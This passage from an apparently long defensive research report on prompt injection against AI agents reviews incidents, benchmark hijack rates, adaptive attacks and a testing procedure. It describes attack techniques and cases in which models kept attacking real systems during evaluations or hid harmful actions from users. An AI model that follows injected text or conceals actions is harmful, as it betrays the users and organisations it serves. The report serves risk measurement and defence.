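| Nx, August 2025 | Loss | Attackers | Search commands and fixes for errors |
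| Tenet, June 2026 | Demonstration, partly at real organisations | Researchers | Almost nothing |
| 0DIN, June 2026 | Demonstration | Researchers | Routine recovery from an error |
| Forever, October 2026 | Attempt | An unknown attacker | Carrying out the written steps |

Scripts suit these attacks because the targets are standard products. Codex looks for the same instruction files on every machine, and Sentry presents errors the same way to every customer, so an attacker can study one copy and then use the same text on thousands of victims. Leaving the planning to the agent saves an attacker more work when each target is different, such as when the attacker wants to learn one company's bid for a contract. If goal-only attacks become common, they will probably appear first in targeted theft.

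### What criminals are doing

There is good evidence that criminals are interested in injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The magazine that published it had reported in April 2026 on ten injection payloads that researchers found in the wild. By August, criminals were developing tools for injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

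Hidden text on a website is evidence of an attempted attack. To show that it caused a loss, someone would need to trace a payment back to an agent that had read the text. An agent instructed to make a payment also needs to do little planning if the attacker supplies the destination.

Government-aligned attackers have also used injection for a different purpose, to interfere with AI tools that analyse code. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a group that did this by putting injected text into a malicious script. The group presumably hoped that a mention of nuclear weapons would make the model refuse to continue. If so, the attack exploited the model's caution and needed no planning from the model.

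Criminals can also get an AI planner without hijacking someone else's agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports findings by the security company Bitsight about an autonomous hacking tool sold in criminal forums. The tool runs on stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to someone's paid AI account. Its owner can state the aim openly rather than disguise it as part of an email.

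That weakens one argument for expecting goal-only hijacks, because an attacker no longer needs the victim's agent for its intelligence. But a criminal's own tool has to break into the company, while a hijacked agent is already logged in, with permission to read the files and often to send mail from a real employee's account. Most attackers would probably hijack an agent mainly for that access, and only secondarily for its ability to plan.

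### Whether a hijacked agent has planned its own attack

Neither these reports nor the incident table by Brodt and colleagues documents an injected agent choosing its own steps against a real victim. In that table, only the shopping chatbot shows reconnaissance.

Both parts of the threat, hijacked agents and models that plan their own attacks, have occurred separately. In the Forever case, someone planted instructions that a working agent began to follow. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes three incidents, all arising from security evaluations, in which models chose their own steps against real systems. In one, an evaluation that Anthropic had authorised ended with a live package on a public registry, and the package reached 15 systems. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it realised it had reached production systems. Mythos 5 worked out it was on the open internet but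 then convinced itself it was in a simulation. A newer internal model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

In these incidents, the testers had openly given the models an offensive task. The results are evidence of the models' competence, but they don't show whether the same models would accept such a task from a stranger's email. Someone judging a deployment can reasonably treat goal-only hijacking as feasible, but these public cases don't document it, so Nx and agentjacking are not proof that it already happens.

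### How common attacks are

The published numbers mostly count opportunities for attack. Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose public Sentry keys would let an attacker submit a fake error report, but only those that also let an agent read the reports are at risk. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports on 120 domains whose guidance files for AI systems mentioned names that nobody had registered. A criminal could register such a name and use it to distribute malware.

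Forever reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. In the same article, it reports that half of the companies it measured had any employees using coding agents. If both figures describe the same companies, nearly every company that uses coding agents has someone running one in Downloads. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that the statistic is muddled.

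Security Boulevard's *Meta’s AI Safety Chief Couldn’t Stop Her Own Agent* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which 88% of organisations confirmed or suspected a security incident involving AI agents in the past year. The figure doesn't separate confirmed incidents from suspected ones, and such incidents needn't involve an injection.

To estimate risk, a company would need to know what share of the outside text its agent reads contains an injection. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

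texts read per year × share containing an injection × end-to-end success rate

Suppose an agent reads 100,000 outside texts a year and 4% of injections succeed. If one text in a million contains an injection, the company should expect 0.004 successful attacks a year, or one every 250 years. If one text in ten thousand does, it should expect 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years. These numbers are invented, but none of the published figures would help a company choose between the two injection rates. Even careful testing of the agent would not reduce that hundredfold uncertainty.

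The share will rise if attackers find injections profitable, and a company with something worth stealing will receive more of them than average. Low numbers in 2026 would therefore be a poor reason to give an agent broad permissions that it will still have in 2028.

### Why the record is unreliable

Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is also advertising, and that nobody has independently checked its figures. Tenet published its agentjacking post on 9 June 2026, and about a week later OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026) reported that the company had raised $6 million for a product that blocks harmful agent actions. Tenet has since announced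 "ghostjacking", and Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* repeats the company's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable.

A commercial motive doesn't make the findings false, and anyone can repeat some of these demonstrations. The larger problem is selection, because a company that tries ten attacks and writes only about the one that worked doesn't tell readers about the other nine. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four research teams that broke AI agents within about ten days in July 2026, and no similar article will count the teams that tried and failed that month. McCarty works for a security vendor too, but his tests are an exception. He published the refusals and the empty lists, which is partly why the tests are useful.

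Victims' records, by contrast, are likely to miss attacks. According to the Gravitee survey, more than half of deployed agents run without security oversight or logging. Even where logs exist, an attack like Tenet's leaves little that looks wrong. As zerberos-blog's *triage agentjacking* explains, the agent logged in as the developer, from the developer's machine, during working hours, so its actions look to an investigator like the developer's ordinary work.

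This probably hides goal-only attacks more than scripted ones. Forever's alert went off because the agent tried to install a package already known to be malicious, and the Nx requests survive because the attackers published them in packages that anyone could download. If an email asks an agent to find out a company's bid, the agent would use the company's own search and mail tools. There may be no known malware to set off an alert, and the only copy of the injected text may be in one employee's inbox.

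The lack of a documented case is therefore fairly good evidence that no goal-only attack has happened on the scale of Nx, because thousands of victims would have noticed, but it is weak evidence that a handful of targeted thefts haven't happened.

An investigator who suspects such a theft needs the text the agent read and a complete list of the tool calls it made afterwards. If the text names each step, the attacker planned the attack. If the text states only an aim and the list shows the agent searching, failing and trying something else, the agent planned it. A company that deletes either record after a few days may never learn that it was attacked, and if it does, it won't be able to tell whether the attacker or the agent did the planning.

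## Estimating how often the agent is hijacked

Few published tests report a hijack rate directly. Most count only the attacks that achieve their aim, which gives a minimum for the hijack rate. This minimum will be close to the hijack rate if the attacker's task is a single tool call, but it can be far below it if the task takes twenty steps.

### Whether better models are easier to hijack

This makes it hard to interpret AgentDojo's 2024 finding that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues ran one generic attack against ten models and compared each model's attack success rate with the share of ordinary user tasks it solved when not under attack. They pointed out that weak models often fail at the attacker's task too.

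Suppose two models each follow 50% of injections, but one completes 20% of the attacks it starts and the other completes 80%. Attacks then succeed 10% of the time against the first and 40% against the second, so the more capable model looks four times as easy to hijack even though the hijack rates are the same. AgentDojo's published rates can't distinguish this case from one in which more capable models follow more injections. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an early exception to the trend. It solved the most user tasks of the ten models and offered a better trade-off between usefulness and security than GPT-4o, which solved nearly as many.

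All ten models are now very old, and later tests with newer ones don't show the same trend.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models across 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent had tools for work such as shopping or finance, in 15 it worked in a code repository, and in 8 it operated a screen with mouse and keyboard. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

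By that standard, 8,648 attempts succeeded. Attempts succeeded most often in tool use, at 4.82%, followed by computer use at 3.13% and coding at 2.51%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%.

These rates are lower than hijack rates because they count only harmful actions that the agent also concealed from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those it also met the requirements for its final answer. For Claude Opus 4.5 the second figure was about 24%, which implies that it carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate was therefore about eight times Claude's for all harmful actions and about seventeen times Claude's for those the user wouldn't notice. The rates for all harmful actions, about 16% and 2%, are the better estimates of how often each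 model was hijacked.

Dziemian and colleagues also checked whether attack success was related to competence, measured by scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was weak (*r* = −0.31), and with so few models, chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, the better models did resist more, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5.

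Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. That fits the data, although six of the nine developers had only one model in the competition, so for those six nobody can tell a family trait from a quirk of one model. Their conclusion implies that developers can train resistance into a model, and that buyers can't infer resistance from how well a model does its job.

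### Why 0.5% is an upper bound in one way only

The competitors knew far more than most real attackers would. They could read the whole conversation up to the injection, and they knew the exact action they had to make the agent take, often including the arguments of the tool call. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn.

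In another respect, the rates understate the risk from a skilled attacker. They count every attempt, including beginners' clumsy drafts, and a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks, those that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time. An attacker using a tested text therefore has a far better chance than 0.5%. Across the competition, participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

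Attacks also transferred between models, mostly from more resistant models to weaker ones. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5. If a company tests a resistant model with attacks collected from weaker ones, a low success rate is very weak evidence that the model is hard to hijack.

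### One model, several hijack rates

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 longer tasks, such as fixing bugs and deploying software. The agents had access to a command line. The researchers hid 56 kinds of attack in places an agent would look, including file names, configuration files and command output. The attackers' aims included leaking keys and creating administrator accounts.

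INFUSE scores each run twice. A language model reads the record and marks the agent as compromised if the injection influenced what it did, which is close to this report's definition of a hijack. Ordinary code then looks for concrete damage, such as a stolen file. On average the first method found compromise in 19.6% of runs and the second in 15.4%. The OpenAI models show how little the ranking follows competence:

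| Model | User tasks solved without an attack | Compromised, according to the judge | Damage found by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.5% | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |

GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5, but the size of the improvement depends on the method. The rate of compromise found by the judge fell by half, while the rate of damage found by the code fell by only a quarter. GPT-5.4's damage rate was also higher than its compromise rate, which is odd. Either the code flagged some runs without a hijack or the judge missed some hijacks, and a comparison with human reviewers found that this judge does tend to miss them.

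GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as another step in the user's task, so it carried out both. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of runs under attack. Users who judge an agent by whether the work got done would not have noticed the attack.

Across models, the compromise rate correlated weakly with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam (*r* = −0.28), and more strongly with the number of steps a model takes when nobody is attacking it (about 0.50). Within a single model, longer runs were no more likely to be compromised, so the second correlation probably isn't explained entirely by longer runs giving an agent more chances to read something hostile. The plots also leave out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the two OpenAI models that solved the most user tasks, so they are poor evidence about the most capable models.

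Claude Sonnet 4.6's low compromise rate in INFUSE, 3.2% of runs, is an artefact. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a spending limit cut its runs short. An agent that stops early has less time to encounter the injection or act on it.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2026) tested injections that use persuasion techniques known to work on people, such as appeals to authority or scarcity. The injections appeared on copies of Gmail, Amazon, LinkedIn and three other sites. Six models followed them in 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. A fake button was more than three times as effective as a fake link, and mentioning the user's own task could multiply the success rate by six. An attacker therefore gains a lot by guessing what users ask for, which is easy when a product does only one thing, such as booking hotels.

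GPT-5 was the most resistant of six models in TRAP and the fourth most vulnerable of 19 in INFUSE. Both results could be right, because the tests used different tasks, attacks and surrounding software, each of which can change the hijacking rate. To examine the software alone, Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their own simple agent program and replayed them with the same models inside Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Only 102 (22%) worked again. Some of the drop is probably due to chance, because the researchers ran each attack once and replayed only those that succeeded. Even so, a rate measured in one agent program is a poor predictor of the same model's rate in another.

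### What the developers' system cards report

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026 and one release behind its current model, has some of the most detailed injection results. They include a benchmark that Gray Swan built in the first half of 2026, with the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

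| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not given | not given | 9.2% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another developer, and most of the rest fell between 24% and 53% at 15 attempts. A competitor published this comparison, although an outside company built the benchmark. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks from their competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which is independent evidence that Google's models have improved.

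TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the injection came directly through chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. Only the second result is relevant to an agent that reads strangers' text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same applies to an injection test with no failures.

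The model a company chooses may not be the one that answers. Fable 5.1 passes requests that look like hacking or dangerous biology to an older model, and code full of injected commands often looks like hacking. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that older models handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A company that upgrades its coding agent to better resist attacks may therefore still have the old model processing much of what the agent reads.

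### Why the number of attempts matters

Sending an email costs almost nothing, so an attacker who fails once can send another. If one attempt succeeds with chance *h*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

The term (1 − *h*)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. With *h* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 50% after seventy, 63% after a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and 95% after three hundred. A hijack rate that looks negligible for one email can therefore be a serious risk when an attacker sends many.

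Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula can greatly overstate or understate the risk. It overstates the risk when some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an agent falls for 10% of attempts in one scenario out of ten and for none in the other nine. The average is still 1%, but an attacker who makes a hundred attempts at one randomly chosen scenario succeeds only about 10% of the time, because no number of attempts works in the other nine.

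According to figures VentureBeat took from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack on a computer-use agent succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised that to 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79%, and 200 would have made success practically certain. Anthropic's later computer-use test has 14 scenarios, and 11 out of 14 is 78.6%, so all 200 attempts probably failed in three scenarios. With safeguards on, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%, or 8 out of 14.

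Attacks in CAISI's repeated tests also succeeded less often than the formula predicts, and success rates varied widely across the five tasks. The tasks included sending a harmless email and downloading and running a malicious program. The most elaborate was to copy the user's largest files, delete them and demand a ransom. Running the malicious program was among the easier tasks and also among the most damaging, since it gives the attacker a foothold for further attacks.

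The formula understates the risk when the attacker learns from failure, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed. But learning requires feedback, and someone who emails a company's assistant may get no reply and not know whether the attack failed. Each further email also gives the company another chance to notice. That attacker would do better to practise on a private copy of the same agent and send only what works.

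Some attackers will accept any victim. Such an attacker also gets a hundred attempts by sending one email to each of a hundred companies. But if the companies all run the same model and receive the same text, the attempts will tend to succeed or fail together. Most of the time few companies are affected, until somebody finds a wording that works and a large share of them are exposed at once.

A test report therefore needs both the share of all attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one of *n* attempts succeeds, with *n* stated, because neither share can be calculated from the other.

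### Attackers who adapt

Most benchmarks replay a fixed set of attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is very easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack but fails against the next one. They designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks aimed at a specific defence. CAISI did this with an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A team from the American and British institutes then developed new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time.

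The team developed its attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others, so the 81% doesn't come from fitting the attacks to the test tasks. The same attacks also worked in the banking, travel and chat settings, which the team hadn't used to develop them.

The model in that experiment is old, but Anthropic's card shows the same effect on models from 2026. The card gives results for two versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks. Probes, in the last column, are an extra safeguard that checks what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

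| Model, with extended thinking | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The first two columns show the same model, Claude Opus 5. Anyone who saw only the first would have thought it a good choice for reading untrusted code. The 90.93% isn't a forecast of real attacks either, because Gray Swan optimised the attacker on the same scenarios used for the test, which Anthropic describes as a highly permissive threat model. A given company's true risk lies somewhere between the two figures, depending on how much effort someone is willing to put into attacking it.

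The probes blocked about four-fifths of the attacks on Opus 5 that would otherwise have worked, but the attacker still got through at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. A safeguard like this is much more useful against an attacker who gets one try than against one who gets 200.

Developers have clearly reduced the hijack rate on fixed benchmarks. Fable 5.1 also did better than Fable 5 against the stronger attacker, though all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 went through the older model behind it. Progress isn't steady within a model family, however. Opus was the most resistant Claude model in the competition, followed by Sonnet, but Sonnet 5 resisted Shade far better than Opus 5 did in coding.

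The weakest setting also varies by test, so a company can't rely on any general ranking of settings by safety. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts beat Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of computer-use cases and 0.3% of coding cases. With Shade the order was reversed, and 0.07% of attempts succeeded in computer use, compared with 56.87% in coding against the stronger version.

Adaptive testing used to require a team of specialists, but agents can now do much of it. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had one agent attack another. The attacker had to write down why an attack should work before trying it. It kept an explanation only after several tests had confirmed it, and then used it to write a single attack for each new case. These attacks succeeded on 47.0% of new cases, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method.

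That average includes tests where the attacker is the user. In the only part made up entirely of indirect injections, the method succeeded in 25.0% of cases on Claude Code and 20.2% on Codex, both running Chinese models, compared with 10.7% and 5.4% for the benchmark's published attacks. The search took at most 100 trial attacks per setup, which an ordinary company could run.

Mao and colleagues also show why the final measurement needs new cases. When they removed the part of the system that reviews the explanations, the success rate fell only from 74.00% to 72.46% during the search, but it fell by almost 18 percentage points on new cases. A tester who looked only at the search results would have thought the review made little difference.

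### Measuring the rate on one's own system

The hijacking rate depends on the model, the surrounding software, the tasks and the attacker, so a company has to measure its own. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) set a good example in *LivePI*. They installed OpenClaw, a personal agent, on a real server and gave it working test accounts for email and three chat services, plus a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They ran 169 attacks through seven channels with each of five models, and between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded, depending on the model.

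Those averages don't show how much the success rate depends on the attack's route. All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded on every model. The most resistant model was hijacked in 10.7% of the 169 attacks, or about 18, so all but about three of its hijackings came from group chats. Removing that agent from shared chats would help far more than changing the model. The model may not be at fault, because an agent program can pass it a stranger's chat message in the role reserved for instructions.

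For the mail assistant, or any similar agent, the measurement could go as follows:

1. **List the exposed interfaces.** For each one, write down the requests that users actually make when the agent reads from it. Include channels that don't feel like outside text, such as calendar invitations, file names and error messages.
2. **Copy the deployment.** Use the same model, agent program, tools, safeguards and thinking settings, but with test accounts and invented data. The thinking setting alone can matter: in Anthropic's computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with extended thinking and 3.57% without it. Record which model answers each request, in case the service switches to an older one.
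3. **Choose aims that are harmless to test and easy to check.** One could be to send an invented bid to an address the testers own. Write each aim both as a script and as a bare goal. Make some resemble the user's task, since those are harder for the agent to recognise as foreign.
4. **Decide beforehand what counts as a hijack.** The first tool call that serves the injected aim and not the user's is a workable rule. Quoting the injection, or warning the user about it, doesn't count. Record separately whether the agent went on to achieve the aim.
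5. **Run known attacks first, several times each.** Prefer attacks that have beaten resistant models. This is a cheap way to find the worst channels, and the result is a minimum.
6. **Let someone adapt.** Give a skilled tester or an automated attacker part of the scenarios, a fixed budget and full knowledge of the defences, which should stay switched on. Then run the attacks they develop on scenarios they haven't seen.
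7. **Report the results by channel.** Give the rate per attempt, the share of scenarios beaten within *n* attempts, and what the attacker knew. Repeat the test whenever the model, the tools or the safeguards change.

If no attack succeeds in *n* independent cases, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level, so small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic found no successful attack on Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios with its strongest safeguards on, making ten attempts at each. Because the ten attempts at each scenario are closely related, the calculation uses 110 cases rather than 1,100. An attacker could therefore still succeed in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios. The attacks had also been developed against an older model.

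The adaptive result from step 6 is the better figure for a company that attackers have reason to single out, such as one bidding for a large contract. For a company that expects only mass-produced attacks, the rate from step 5 is closer to what it will face this year. That rate will go out of date as soon as attackers start using better texts, and the company may not hear when they do.

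## Estimating how much a hijacked agent completes

A hijack helps an attacker little unless the agent completes the attacker's task, or at least a damaging part of it. The completion rate, which measures this, should rise with the model's competence. Decent evidence supports this, but several studies that people cite for it show less than they appear to.

### WASP and "security through incompetence"

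*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured hijacking and completion separately for five models. The tests ran on working copies of GitLab, where programmers share code, and a Reddit-like forum, both filled with pages from the real sites. The attacker could do only what an ordinary visitor can, such as open an issue or write a post or comment.

The test used 21 attacker goals, 12 for GitLab and 9 for the forum. These included deleting the user's project, making the attacker one of its owners, changing the email address on the user's account and sending a scam message. The users' requests were easy, such as upvoting a post. Each goal ran with two user requests and two styles of injection, for 84 cases per agent. A language model judged from each record whether the agent had left its user's task, and ordinary code checked whether the agent had reached the attacker's goal.

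| Model | Hijacks | Completed attacks | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 72 (85.7%) | 14 (16.7%) | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42 (50.0%) | 3 (3.6%) | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 (33.3%) | 2 (2.4%) | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 19 (22.6%) | 1 (1.2%) | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 (51.2%) | 2 (2.4%) | 5% |

The counts follow from the published percentages, and the last column assumes that every completed attack also counted as a hijack.

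Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence" because the agents were easy to divert but not capable enough to finish the attack. To see where the attacks failed, the researchers labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for all 21 goals. In nearly half of the runs, the first action after the injection served the attacker. After that, the agent sometimes returned to the user's request. Often it got lost and clicked on things that helped neither the user nor the attacker, even when its written reasoning showed it was still pursuing the attacker's goal.

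Most of these completion rates are based on very few attacks. GPT-4o completed 1 of 19 hijacks, which is compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 1% to 25%, so the difference between its 5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 7% isn't evidence of a real difference between the models. The evidence that o1 completes a larger share of hijacks is stronger. The other four models together completed 8 of 132, or 6%, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between that rate and o1's, although the cases reuse the same 21 goals and so aren't independent.

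But o1 also had an easier job. It received each page as text and could open an address with one command, while the Claude models had to read screenshots, move a mouse and log in first. GPT-4o-mini is a fairer comparison because it ran in the same program as o1, though that run isn't in the table above. GPT-4o-mini completed none of the 45 injections it followed, while o1 completed 14 of the 72 it followed. This is good evidence that the stronger model finishes more when the software is the same.

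Preventing hijacks may not prevent many successful attacks. When the researchers moved o1's standing instructions to a different message role, its hijacks fell from 72 to 49, but completed attacks fell only from 14 to 13. If every hijack had been equally likely to succeed, about 9 or 10 attacks would still have been completed. The change may mostly have stopped hijacks that would have failed anyway, though with so few completed attacks, the result could also be due to chance.

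The agents were about as bad at ordinary work. Without any attack, o1 completed 21% of the harder everyday tasks from the same two sites, GPT-4o 14%, GPT-4o-mini 11% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2%. As an easy first estimate, a company can guess that a hijacked agent will finish attacks about as often as the agent normally finishes multi-step tasks of similar length for users.

WASP's scripted injections named both the page to visit and the action to take there, so the completion rates measure how well an agent operates a website, not how well it plans. These models would presumably have done worse if given only a goal.

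All five models are very old. No published rerun seems to give both rates for the leading models of late 2026.

### Ignored attacks and bungled attacks

A better model will bungle fewer attacks, but it won't necessarily ignore more of them.

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied this in teams of agents that pass their output to one another. In their data-theft attacks, the injected text had to get one agent to read a database and another to write code that sent the data out. Usually it also had to get itself copied from agent to agent. They report that teams running on GPT-4o ignored 66% of the self-copying attacks, while teams running on the older GPT-3.5 ignored only 9%. They conclude that GPT-4o resists attacks better but is more dangerous once compromised.

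Those percentages come from a chart of why attacks failed, and Lee and Tiwari also report that GPT-3.5 resisted more attacks overall, so they are probably shares of the failed attacks rather than of all attacks. Suppose that 20 of 100 attacks fail on GPT-4o and 70 of 100 on GPT-3.5. GPT-4o has then ignored about 13 attacks and GPT-3.5 about 6. If the failures are 10 and 80 instead, each model has ignored about 7. GPT-4o ignored more attacks only if GPT-3.5 had fewer than about seven times as many failures. That is likely, but the percentages don't establish it.

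The finding about mistakes is better supported. If the percentages are shares of failures, 91% of failed attacks on GPT-3.5 failed for reasons other than the model ignoring them. It copied the injected text incompletely, mixed it up with the user's request, did nothing or produced an error. For GPT-4o the figure was 34%.

On more recent models, bungling has nearly disappeared as a cause of failure, at least in one set of tests. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) studies attacks that get an agent to use something it has access to on the attacker's behalf, and sorts the failures by cause:

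| Why the attack failed | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refused, asked for confirmation or raised a similar concern | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Agent didn't use the resource and raised no concern | 41.3% | 44.2% |
| Agent tried and failed | 8.0% | 5.1% |

Attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 84.1% of runs, and its agent tried and failed in only about 0.8%, so it almost always finished an attack once it started. Some runs in the middle row may reflect incompetence, because an agent that never uses the resource might not have worked out how. Even so, the models in WASP finished far less of what they started, between 5% and 19%, although WASP's tasks may also have been harder.

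*The Agent in the Middle* (2026) found something similar for attacks on web applications that pass through a coding agent. Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build each carried 38 to 40 of 44 attacks through to the target, and completed 76% to 83% of ordinary task attempts. Too few attacks failed for the agents to be ranked. The failures that stopped attacks also disrupted legitimate work, and there was no sign that the agents were picking out malicious requests. If a company's agent stops attacks only because it is unreliable, users will probably complain, and the obvious fix, a better model, would probably let more attacks through.

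### One model at three levels of effort

Comparisons between models can't isolate competence, because each model also had its own safety training. Varying only how much a single model reasons before acting is more informative. Sun and Zhang (2026) did this in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, with GPT-6 Astra running in Codex and controlling a simulated robot arm.

Their 36 tasks include three sources of harm. In some, a well-meaning user asks for something that is dangerous in the circumstances, such as wiping electronics with a wet cloth. In others, the user openly asks for something harmful. The rest are indirect injections, in which an email, a software update or the output of a device driver contains the attacker's text. These are the cases that ended in harm:

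| Reasoning effort | Well-meaning user | Malicious user | Injection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 of 17 | 4 of 8 | 10 of 11 | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| Medium | 13 of 17 | 5 of 8 | 9 of 11 | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| High | 16 of 17 | 7 of 7 | 10 of 11 | 33 of 35 (94%) |

Sun and Zhang published percentages, and these are the counts that fit them. One malicious-user case seems to be missing at high effort.

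The model never refused or asked for confirmation at any of the three reasoning-effort levels. Every case that didn't end in harm was therefore a failed attempt, and the rise from 72% to 94% came from better execution. This is unusually direct evidence that more reasoning leads a model to complete a larger share of harmful tasks when its willingness stays the same. Low and medium effort differ by only one case, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

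None of the increase came from injections, however. The agent completed 10 of 11 at both low and high effort, and the dip to 82% in between is again a difference of one case. The low-effort result left hardly any room to improve. The injected tasks may also have been easy to finish. In one, an email gave a false specification for the arm, and the agent cut a joint's permitted rotation from 320 to 40 degrees. Attacks on the robot's settings, like this one, counted as complete once the agent had saved the change, even if the arm never moved.

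The study therefore supports the general claim that competence increases harm, but it can't show that a hijacked agent completes more when it reasons more. Testing that would require repeating the comparison with injected tasks long enough for the model to fail at low effort.

### Two studies that link competence to attack success

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) built five simulated teams of agents for work such as travel planning and writing software. One agent in each team secretly tried to talk the others into one of 238 harmful actions. A separate model rated the quality of each team's work. Across models, teams that produced better work were also more likely to perform the harmful action. Teams using the small version of Llama, an open model from Meta, performed it 67.6% of the time,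 and those using the large version did so 81.7% of the time.

The traitor ran on the same model as its victims, though, so a better model also made the attacker more persuasive. Nöther and colleagues also tested fixed text that arrived in a tool's output, as in an ordinary indirect injection. In that test, the gap between the two Llama models shrank from 14 percentage points to about 3 (27.5% and 30.9%), and the larger model was safer in two of the four settings. Most of the original gap may have come from differences in how persuasive the attacker was. A reasoning model, Qwen3, also had the lowest rate of the eight models in the traitor test, at 40.1%.

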